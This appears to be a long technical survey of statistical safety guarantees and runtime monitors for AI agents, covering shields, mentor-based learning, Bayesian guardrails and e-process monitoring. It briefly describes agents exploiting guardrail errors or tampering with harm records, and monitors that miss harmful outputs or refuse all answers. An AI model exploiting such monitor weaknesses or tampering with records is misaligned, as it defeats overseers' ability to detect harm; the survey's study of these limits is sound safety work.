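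Another shortcut is to look only a fixed number of steps ahead. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this and ignores past risk to keep the computation manageable. Its limit starts over at every step, so treating it as a lifetime limit would be the renewal mistake. The agent can also still reach a state where no action meets the limit. *RECREG* (2026) lets the agent act freely at step t only if a safe backup policy could take over afterwards with a risk below ε_t. Its proof bounds the total risk by adding up the ε_t with the union bound, so the operator must still choose values whose sum stays within the lifetime budget.

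### Learning safely from a mentor

A shield needs a model of what is dangerous before the agent starts. Without that model, the agent cannot learn what is dangerous by trial and error if the first error is irreversible. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) let the agent ask a mentor instead. In each round, the agent receives an input and either chooses an action or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do.

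The *payoff* of a round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. It is one minus the hazard, so the product of all the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in every round. The agent tries to maximize this product, although it never observes the payoffs. Its *regret* is the mentor's product minus its own.

Plaut and colleagues want both the total regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to go to zero as the number of rounds T grows. The usual aim in this field is for the average regret per round to go to zero, which would be far too weak here because a tiny average can still add up to near-certain catastrophe.

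In general, an agent that asks a mentor for help in a vanishing share of rounds cannot guarantee a low chance of causing a catastrophe. For any such agent, there are problems in which the mentor is perfectly safe but the agent's chance of causing a catastrophe approaches 100%, even if the agent knows all the inputs in advance.

The proof divides the inputs, numbers between 0 and 1, into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions carries no risk and the other carries a small one, and the agent can't infer the safe action in one section from the safe actions in others. With 10 billion rounds, 100 million sections and a million questions, the agent has to guess in at least 99% of the sections. In one such problem, no wrong guess carries a risk above five in a billion, but there are so many wrong guesses that the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about four in a million.

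Plaut and colleagues avoid this impossibility result by making two assumptions. The first, *local generalization*, is that an action the mentor chose for a similar input is nearly as safe as the mentor's action for the current one. The loss in safety is at most a constant L times the distance between the two inputs. The impossibility result holds even under this assumption, so it is not enough by itself.

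The other assumption is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies that an agent could learn in a setting without catastrophes. For example, a mentor might approve every payment below some fixed amount and reject the rest, so the agent only has to learn the amount. For some classes, Plaut and colleagues also have to assume that the inputs are partly random, because an opponent who could pick every input could keep choosing ones the agent is unsure about.

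Their algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight, asks the mentor at random times and lowers the weight of policies that disagree with the answers. This limits the number of mistakes. The agent also asks for help if the present input is too far from any earlier one for which the mentor chose the proposed action, so each remaining mistake is small. If n numbers describe an input, then, apart from constant factors,

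total regret ≤ T^(−1/(2n+1)) × log T

number of questions ≤ T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) × log T

As the run gets longer, the regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question both go to zero. A longer run can be safer in total because the agent asks more questions overall, though less often.

The guarantee is weak at realistic scales. Take the fleet's 1.1 × 10^10 actions, with the constants set to one. When each input is a single number, the regret bound is about 1%, but the bound on questions allows the agent to ask on about half of all steps. When each input is ten numbers, the regret bound is above 1, so it is useless, and it does not fall to 1% until about 10^91 steps. Describing an agent's situation would take far more than ten numbers.

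The agent is also only about as safe as its mentor. If the mentor would almost certainly cause a catastrophe while doing the fleet's work, an agent with zero regret could do the same. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications for which no safe mentor exists.

The earlier work left open whether an agent could also earn high reward when some of its actions are irreversible. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves that it can, under similar assumptions. However, the paper guarantees only that the average gap in reward between the agent and its mentor goes to zero.

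### A pessimistic agent

The mentor's answers can also protect against harms that nobody has thought of. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that assigns a credence to each world model in a possibly infinite list. At every step, it selects models from the most credible down until their combined credence exceeds a threshold β, for example 99%. It then chooses the policy whose lowest expected reward across these models is highest. If the mentor seems likely to do much better, or if every policy might earn nothing, it lets the mentor act.

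Let E be any event that has never happened, such as a particular kind of catastrophe. The agent's list includes a model that matches the real world exactly until E happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. Observations made before E can't make this model less likely relative to the true one. While the agent is considering this model, any action that would cause E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses something else or defers to the mentor, even if the designers never described E or thought of it.

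The danger is that the agent might lose faith in the true model, and with it in the model that warns of E. Cohen and Hutter show that one divided by the credence in the true model never rises in expectation, so the supermartingale argument applies again. If w is the agent's initial credence in the true model, and its initial credence in the warning model is c_E times as large, then

P(the agent ever causes E for the first time) ≤ (1 − β)/(c_E × w)

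For example, if w is one in a million and c_E is one in a thousand, a 1% limit requires 1 − β to be 10^-11. The agent must then consider nearly every model it finds remotely possible, and it may defer to the mentor for a very long time. Cohen and Hutter prove that the rate of deferring eventually goes to zero, but they don't prove how soon. They suggest having the mentor act alone at first, which would raise the agent's credence in the true model. The full calculation is still intractable, and they offer the agent as an ideal for practical systems to approximate.

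The guarantee also doesn't cover events that the mentor's own action completes. In one of the paper's examples, the mentor picks heads or tails with a fair coin, and heads earns more. The agent learns to pick heads more often, so an observer eventually becomes 99% sure that the coin isn't fair. If the agent is pessimistic enough, it is unlikely to make the choice that brings the observer to 99%, so the mentor usually does. The agent's earlier actions could similarly create the conditions for a catastrophe that an innocent action by the mentor then triggers. That catastrophe would still count against the lifetime risk budget.

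### When the model is slightly wrong

Suppose that a model gives the next event the wrong probability by at most ε, whatever has happened so far and whatever the agent does. One can then imagine the model and the real world running side by side, with a chance of at most ε that they come apart at any step. As with the world model in Dalrymple and colleagues' footnote, these chances add up to at most nε over n steps. Until the two come apart, they produce the same history. Therefore

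P(failure within n steps) ≤ the model's failure probability + nε

*Characterization and computation of infinite horizon specifications over Markov processes* (2012) states that a bound on the error of one step does not, in general, extend to an infinite horizon. For example, a model that leaves out the fire is wrong by only one in a million per step, but it predicts a lifetime risk of one in a million when the true risk is 100%.

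Other errors do not accumulate like this. If the true chance of gaining a backup is 65% instead of two thirds, the error is 1.7 percentage points per step, and nε exceeds 100% after 60 steps. But the actual risk of ever running out of backups rises only from one in a million to four in a million. The certificate (0.35/0.65)^m covers both cases because it holds whenever the chance of a gain is at least 65%.

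An operator can therefore look for a policy that is safe in every model compatible with the data. The shield in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this by learning a range of possible probabilities and using the worst case, which guarantees the required safety in the real environment with a stated confidence. But if the range includes even a tiny chance of sudden failure from every state, then in the worst case the system is certain to fail eventually. Observations alone can't rule out that chance, because the 3/n bound stays above zero for any finite number of them, so some other argument has to show that the chance is zero.

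The same problem affects the other methods. The shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues requires exact knowledge of the probabilities that matter for safety. Over a 1,000-step game of Pac-Man, an error of one in 100,000 per step could double a 1% risk. In *ProSh*, errors in the learned cost estimates raise the bound by as much as 2Δ/(1 − γ), where Δ is the largest error and γ is the discount factor. This term grows without limit as γ approaches 1, the value at which late failures count in full.

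The agent that Plaut, Zhu and Russell describe has no world model, but it relies on similar inputs being similarly safe. Two emails can differ by only one digit in a bank account number, and only one may be fraudulent. If such exceptions arise with probability ε per step and the agent gets them wrong, they can raise its risk by up to nε over n steps. The pessimistic agent's guarantee assumes that the true model is on its list. If the closest model on the list is off by ε per step, the real-world bound is that model's bound plus nε.

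For the thousand agents, keeping this extra term below half a percentage point over three years requires an error of less than 5 × 10^-13 per action. Nobody could show that a model of a language model's behavior on the open web is that accurate. It is more realistic to prove that a small permission program makes certain actions impossible, and to apply the certificate only to the harms those actions could cause.

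## Monitoring a running system with tests that stay valid

A certificate is valid only while its assumptions hold, and these can fail after deployment, for example when a developer updates the model or attackers invent a new kind of input. The operator therefore has to keep testing the agents while they work. Most statistical tests, however, are valid only for one look at a sample whose size the tester chose in advance, so the operator can't simply repeat them as records of the agents' actions arrive through the day.

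### Why repeated looks mislead

Suppose the operator wants to show that a recoverable failure, such as a wrongful deletion that staff can restore, happens less than once in 10,000 actions. By the 3/n rule, 30,000 actions without a failure support this with 95% confidence. If one failure has occurred by then, the operator can continue to 47,400 actions and make the same claim if there are no more, because one or fewer failures would again have only a 5% chance at a rate of one in 10,000. The table shows what happens if failures are independent and the agent's true failure rate is one in 10,000 actions.

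| Actions so far | Failures allowed | Chance of passing at this look alone | Chance of having passed by now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 47,400 | 1 | 5% | 7.6% |
| 63,000 | 2 | 5% | 9.4% |
| 77,500 | 3 | 5% | 10.8% |

Each time the operator checks the results, a bad agent gets another chance to pass. The probability of wrongly passing it therefore accumulates as the probability of failure does, but more slowly, because successive checks share most of their data. If the operator keeps checking forever, the agent is certain to pass eventually.

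*Always Valid Inference* (2015) demonstrates the same problem with simulated data that contain no effect. By 10,000 observations, repeated testing had produced false positives at more than twice the intended rate, even under a stopping rule that also considered the test's statistical power. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulates a survey whose analysts test for an effect after every ten respondents, from the 100th to the 2,500th. Ordinary tests produced far too many false positives, while tests designed for continuous monitoring kept the rate below the intended 5%. Companies that run experiments on their websites have the same problem, and *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes a service that Adobe released to solve it.

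### E-processes and Ville's inequality

These methods rely on an *e-process*, a running score of the evidence against a hypothesis. The score starts at 1 and is never negative. If the hypothesis is true, the expected score when the tester stops is at most 1, even if the tester uses the data to decide when to stop. A guarantee that holds under any such stopping rule is called *anytime-valid*.

Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, describe the score as a gambler's wealth. The gambler starts with one dollar and bets against the hypothesis, at odds that would not be profitable on average if the hypothesis were true. If the gambler gets rich anyway, that is evidence against it.

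*Ville's inequality* says how strong the evidence is. If the hypothesis is true, then for an e-process E_t,

P(E_t ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching 20 dollars. The gambler's expected final wealth is at most one dollar, so the chance of reaching 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. This is the same argument that bounded the chance of failure by a danger score, except that the event is now rejecting a true hypothesis.

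The tester can therefore reject the hypothesis as soon as the score reaches 1/α. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) notes that this suits machine-learning systems that make predictions continuously, because testers don't have to fix a sample size or limit how often they check the results. The tester can also estimate a failure rate by running a separate e-process for each possible rate and keeping the rates that haven't been rejected. *Regularized e-processes* (2024) explains that the resulting confidence set is valid whatever rule the tester uses to decide when to stop.

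### Testing a failure rate of one in 10,000

To reject the hypothesis that the failure rate is at least 10^-4, the operator picks a lower rate q that the agents might achieve, and starts the score at 1. After each clean step, the operator multiplies the score by

(1 − q)/(1 − 10^-4)

and after each failure by

q/10^-4

If the hazard is exactly 10^-4, the expected multiplier is q + (1 − q) = 1. If the hazard is higher, failures are more frequent and the expected multiplier is below 1. The score is therefore an e-process. The steps need not be independent, as long as the hypothesis is that the hazard is at least 10^-4 at every step, whatever happened before.

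With α = 5%, the score has to reach 20. The choice of q determines how quickly that happens:

| q | Clean steps needed | Extra steps after each failure | If the true rate is 10^-5 | If the true rate is 5 × 10^-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | One failure ends the test | 74% chance of passing | 22% chance of passing |
| 10^-5 | 33,300 | 25,600 | Passes after 44,700 steps on average | 51% chance of ever passing |
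| 5 × 10^-5 | 59,900 | 13,900 | Passes after 69,600 steps on average | Passes after 195,000 steps on average |

With q = 0, a failure multiplies the score by zero, and the test is the 3/n rule. An operator can check a clean record as often as they like without inflating the error, provided they abandon the test at the first failure. With q = 10^-5, the test takes 11% longer if there are no failures, but the agent can still pass after a few failures. For all three values of q, an agent with a failure rate of exactly 10^-4 has a 5% chance of passing, even if the test runs forever.

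An operator who doesn't know which q to use can run two tests and average their scores, because an average of e-processes is also an e-process. With q = 10^-5 and q = 5 × 10^-5, the average score reaches 20 after about 38,900 clean steps.

So far, a high score has meant that the agents are better than feared. To raise an alarm when they are worse than promised, the operator tests the opposite kind of hypothesis, such as that the hazard is at most 10^-5. With q = 10^-4, the operator multiplies the score by ten after each failure and reduces it slightly after each clean step. Two failures in the first 17,900 steps raise the score to at least 20 and trigger the alarm.

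A long clean record can make this alarm slow to respond if the agent suddenly becomes dangerous. After 100,000 clean steps, the score is about 1/8,100, and it would take six failures in quick succession to raise it above 20. The operator can avoid this by starting a new test from time to time, but each one adds another chance of a false alarm, so the operator has to divide α among the tests.

### What the monitor guarantees

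Ville's inequality limits the chance of a false conclusion, but not the chance of harm. An operator can safely check an anytime-valid test repeatedly, but the test doesn't make rare failures easier to observe. The thousand agents complete 30,000 actions in about four minutes. If none of these fails, the operator can reject a failure rate of 10^-4, but a rate just below that would still mean about 1.1 million failures in three years. Rejecting the rate that fits the 1% budget for irreversible harm would take 3.3 trillion clean actions, as it did under the 3/n rule.

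A 5% error rate is also too high if the operator relies on the test alone to meet a 1% budget, because a fleet that is almost certain to cause irreversible harm would have a 5% chance of passing. Reducing α to 0.5% raises the required score from 20 to 200, which takes about 53,000 clean actions instead of 30,000.

A monitor cannot undo the first irreversible failure, so it must watch for events that people can still recover from, or for *precursors*, events that tend to come before the harm. Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor, for example, warns of coming violations.

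Limiting the number of precursors limits the risk of harm only if the operator also knows how often a precursor leads to harm. Suppose a permission program blocks attempts to delete protected records, and an e-process has shown that the agents make such attempts on fewer than one action in 10,000. Over three years they may make up to 1.1 million attempts. To stay within the 1% budget, the chance that an attempt gets past the program must be below about 9 × 10^-9. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take about 330 million test attempts with none getting through. That may be feasible for a small program that can be tested automatically, but the test attempts would have to resemble the real ones.

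The link between precursors and harm can also change. A more capable model might make fewer clumsy attempts that the program blocks and more attempts that the program fails to detect. The count of blocked attempts would then fall, making the system look safer as the danger grew. Other harms may have no precursor that anyone has thought to record.

### Sharing the error among model versions

When a developer replaces the model, the old model's record of clean steps no longer describes the system in use. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose safety guarantees for agents that combine several layers of checks. They say that after an update, developers must re-estimate the probabilities behind the guarantee from new runs.

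An operator who lets the old score run on after an update could clear a bad model. Suppose the old version has completed 29,900 clean steps and the new one fails at a rate of 10^-4. With q = 0, the new version needs fewer than 100 clean steps to take the score to 20, and it has a 99% chance of completing 100. Ville's inequality doesn't rule this out, because the hypothesis was that the hazard had been at least 10^-4 at *every* step, and the old version had already made that false. A change in the agents' inputs can cause the same mistake without any update.

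Each version therefore needs its own test, starting from 1, and its own share of α. If version j gets a share α_j, the chance of ever clearing a bad version is at most the sum of the shares, by the union bound. If nobody knows how many versions there will be, the operator can use the convergent schedule from the risk budget, α_j = 6α/(π²j²). With α = 5% and q = 0, this gives:

| Version | Share of α | Clean steps needed |
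|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 34,900 |
| 10 | 0.030% | 81,000 |
| 100 | 0.00030% | 127,000 |

Shrinking shares of the risk budget eventually forced the fleet to stop almost all work, but shrinking shares of α only require it to collect somewhat more evidence, because every clean step multiplies the score. Dividing the share by 100 adds 46,000 clean steps to the number required. Even version 100 needs only 127,000, which the thousand agents complete in under 20 minutes.

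*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) uses this schedule to restart tests of a language model that keeps learning. In its experiments, a restart withdraws all existing certificates, and getting new ones takes roughly 100 to 400 rounds. An operator who updates the model more often than that might never have a valid certificate. Bensalem and colleagues consider anytime-valid methods a promising way to update guarantees step by step as conditions change, but they say nobody has yet built them into a system with several layers of checks.

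### A guardrail for each action

All of these tests judge agents by their past actions. Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* calls ordinary safety tests spot checks and suggests assessing each action before the AI takes it. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) works out a mathematical version of this proposal.

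Their guardrail considers many theories of how the world works. Each theory has a credence, which Bayes' rule updates with every observation, and each gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm. One of the theories is true, but nobody knows which. The guardrail therefore rejects the action if the highest probability of harm under any plausible theory exceeds a threshold C.

The guardrail ranks theories by credence and treats a theory as plausible if its credence is at least a fraction *a* of the combined credence of that theory and all theories ranked above it. A smaller *a* admits more theories and makes the guardrail more cautious.

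If the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the guardrail can follow a simpler rule and use only the theory with the highest product of credence and probability of harm. That theory's probability of harm is eventually an upper bound on the true probability, but the theorem doesn't give the number of observations needed.

An agent's actions affect what it observes next, so its observations are not independent. For this case, Bengio and colleagues prove an anytime-valid bound, which holds at every step from the start. Let w be the initial credence in the true theory. If *a* is less than δ × w, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the guardrail's estimate for any action.

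Like the guarantee for Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, the proof relies on the fact that one divided by the credence in the true theory never rises in expectation. By Ville's inequality, the chance that this credence ever falls below δ × w is at most δ. If it never does, the true theory always counts as plausible, so the highest estimate among the plausible theories is at least as high as the true theory's.

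Even so, the harm probabilities of accepted actions add up. Bengio and colleagues calculate that if every action has a 10% chance of harm, the chance of harm within 25 actions is about 93%. They also observed this in a simulation in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten options, collects a reward each time, and triggers an explosion if the reward is too high. One guardrail knew the true theory, so it estimated the risk without error. It prevented almost all explosions when C was small enough, but explosions were frequent with C = 0.1. For the thousand agents, a guardrail with C = 10^-6 could let through 11,000 irreversible harms in three years without ever accepting an action above that threshold.

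To keep to a lifetime budget, the operator can add up the guardrail's estimates for accepted actions and reject any action that would take the total above B, instead of relying on a fixed threshold. The probability that any estimate is ever too low is at most δ, and if none is, the true risks add up to at most B. The lifetime failure probability is therefore at most B + δ, so setting each to 0.5% keeps it within 1%. This guarantee needs the anytime-valid bound because, if each of n estimates had its own separate chance δ of being too low, the overall chance of an error could reach nδ.

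However, a guardrail strict enough to keep the total risk within the budget would probably reject almost everything a useful agent might do. If the true theory starts with a credence of one in a million, δ = 0.5% requires *a* to be below 5 × 10^-9. If the most credible theory has a credence of 1%, about 900 million theories could then count as plausible. To complete their work within the budget, the agents would need actions whose highest estimate under any of these theories averages no more than 4.6 × 10^-13. In the simulation, the guardrail also rejected almost all actions when *a* was close to zero. When *a* was close to 1, it rejected few and explosions were frequent.

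Bengio and colleagues list overcaution among the open problems, along with the amount of computation needed and the errors of the neural networks that would have to approximate the calculations. The agent proposing the actions might also learn to exploit these errors.

The observations also show only whether somebody *recorded* harm. A theory about recorded harm and a theory about real harm fit them equally well until the recording fails, after which the theory about recorded harm fits better. The guardrail can still help prevent the first instance of tampering with the records if the safety specification counts tampering as harm.

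### Monitors for language models

Researchers have also tested practical monitors on language models. The monitors in *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) and *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) check individual runs and raise an alarm if one seems to be going wrong. Khosravi and Huo's method monitors a whole stream of answers and selects which ones to release.

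| Method | Error it controls | Period | What may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadhuka and colleagues | Flagging a run that would have succeeded | One run | Nothing: new runs must come from the same distribution as the calibration runs |
| Schirmer and colleagues | Flagging a safe run, or missing an unsafe one | One run | Nothing, as above |
| Khosravi and Huo | Too many failures among released answers | The whole stream | Inputs and model, within limits |

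In E-valuator, a second model scores the agent's work after every step. The monitor then estimates how many times more likely the scores so far would be in a failing run than in a successful one. The exact ratio would be an e-process against the hypothesis that the run will succeed, and the monitor could raise an alarm when it reached 1/α. But the monitor estimates the ratio from a few hundred earlier runs, and the estimate may not be an e-process.

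Sadhuka and colleagues therefore base the threshold on the highest ratio that each successful calibration run reached at any step. They choose a threshold that at most a fraction α of successful runs should exceed, with an allowance for sampling error. Because it is based on each run's highest ratio, the threshold already accounts for checking the ratio repeatedly during a run.

They tested this on six sets of mathematics and general questions with three different agents. The table shows the results on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several pieces of information, with false alarms limited to 40%. One competing method uses a refinement of Ville's inequality from *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023). This refinement lowers the threshold by a random amount at the last step.

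| Method | False alarms | Failing runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Raw scores with a calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |
| Raw scores with no calibration | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio with the randomised Ville threshold | 41% | 84% |

Stopping bad runs early also saves computation. On a set of mathematics problems, an agent monitored by E-valuator kept 86% of its original accuracy while generating 84% as much text.

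The false-alarm limit applies to each run separately, so if the thousand agents each complete 100 tasks a day, a 1% limit allows about 1,000 false alarms a day. Stricter limits require more calibration data. With the settings in the paper, a 1% limit requires at least 765 successful runs, and a limit of one in a million requires about 18 million.

Schirmer and colleagues use a simpler monitor that raises an alarm when a safety score falls below a fixed threshold. They set the threshold from labelled runs to keep the false-alarm rate within its limit, either on average or with high probability. On mathematics problems, their monitor caught about as many wrong solutions as the calibrated E-valuator and flagged them earlier, about halfway through. A version of E-valuator that used Ville's threshold exceeded its false-alarm limits of 5% and 10% on one of the two models. This again suggests that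 an estimated e-process can't be trusted without calibration.

In tests on harmful conversations, the monitors caught nearly all harmful outputs when they used a scoring model trained for the dataset being tested. With a general-purpose safety model on another dataset, they caught less than 80%. A monitor can therefore stay within its false-alarm limit and still miss more than a fifth of harmful outputs.

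The same calibration can limit missed detections instead, which matters more for irreversible harm. But this requires examples of unsafe runs, and limiting missed detections to one in a million would take about a million examples. If the harm has never happened, the operator would have to produce the examples artificially and show that they resemble real cases.

Khosravi and Huo allow more to change. In their main example, a hospital's medical assistant learns from new cases every week, and the hospital's contract says that at most 5% of released answers may fail an automatic check. The system gives every answer a confidence score and tests 15 possible cutoffs. Each cutoff has its own e-process, which tests the hypothesis that too many answers above that cutoff would fail. The system uses the least strict cutoff that has passed. With high probability, the share of failures among released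 answers stays below the limit at all times, apart from an allowance that shrinks as the number of released answers grows.

The inputs and the model may change, but each round's model and confidence scores must be fixed before the result of that round's check is known. Less confident answers must also fail at least as often as more confident ones. Most importantly, a cutoff that is safe must not become unsafe before the next restart. Khosravi and Huo suggest restarting every 1,000 to 2,000 rounds under moderate change, and more often if the model changes quickly. The method makes sense only if the result of the check arrives after the decision to release, because if the hospital could run the check first, it could withhold every answer that failed.

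The method kept the failure rate among released answers within its limit in all 480 simulated streams, which came from eight sets of medical, legal, financial and other questions. On one set of medical questions, the model was wrong 31.5% of the time, but only 11.4% of the released answers were wrong, below the limit of 20%. However, the system released only 39% of its answers. One competing method also never exceeded the limits but released nothing in 26 of 48 settings, and another exceeded them in 142 of the 480 streams. The first method also stayed within its limits in 100 repetitions based on 10,300 rounds with models that were learning as they went.

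Khosravi and Huo then rearranged the questions to simulate sudden changes in the inputs. Across these 160 streams, the method again had no violations, but it released no answers in 9 of the 16 settings. This contradicts the paper's claim that the method keeps releasing answers in every setting. Withholding everything is a safe response to a change the monitor can't assess, but it would leave the hospital without its assistant. The error limits in these experiments ranged from 5% to 40% of released answers, so they are suitable only for errors that somebody can correct afterwards.
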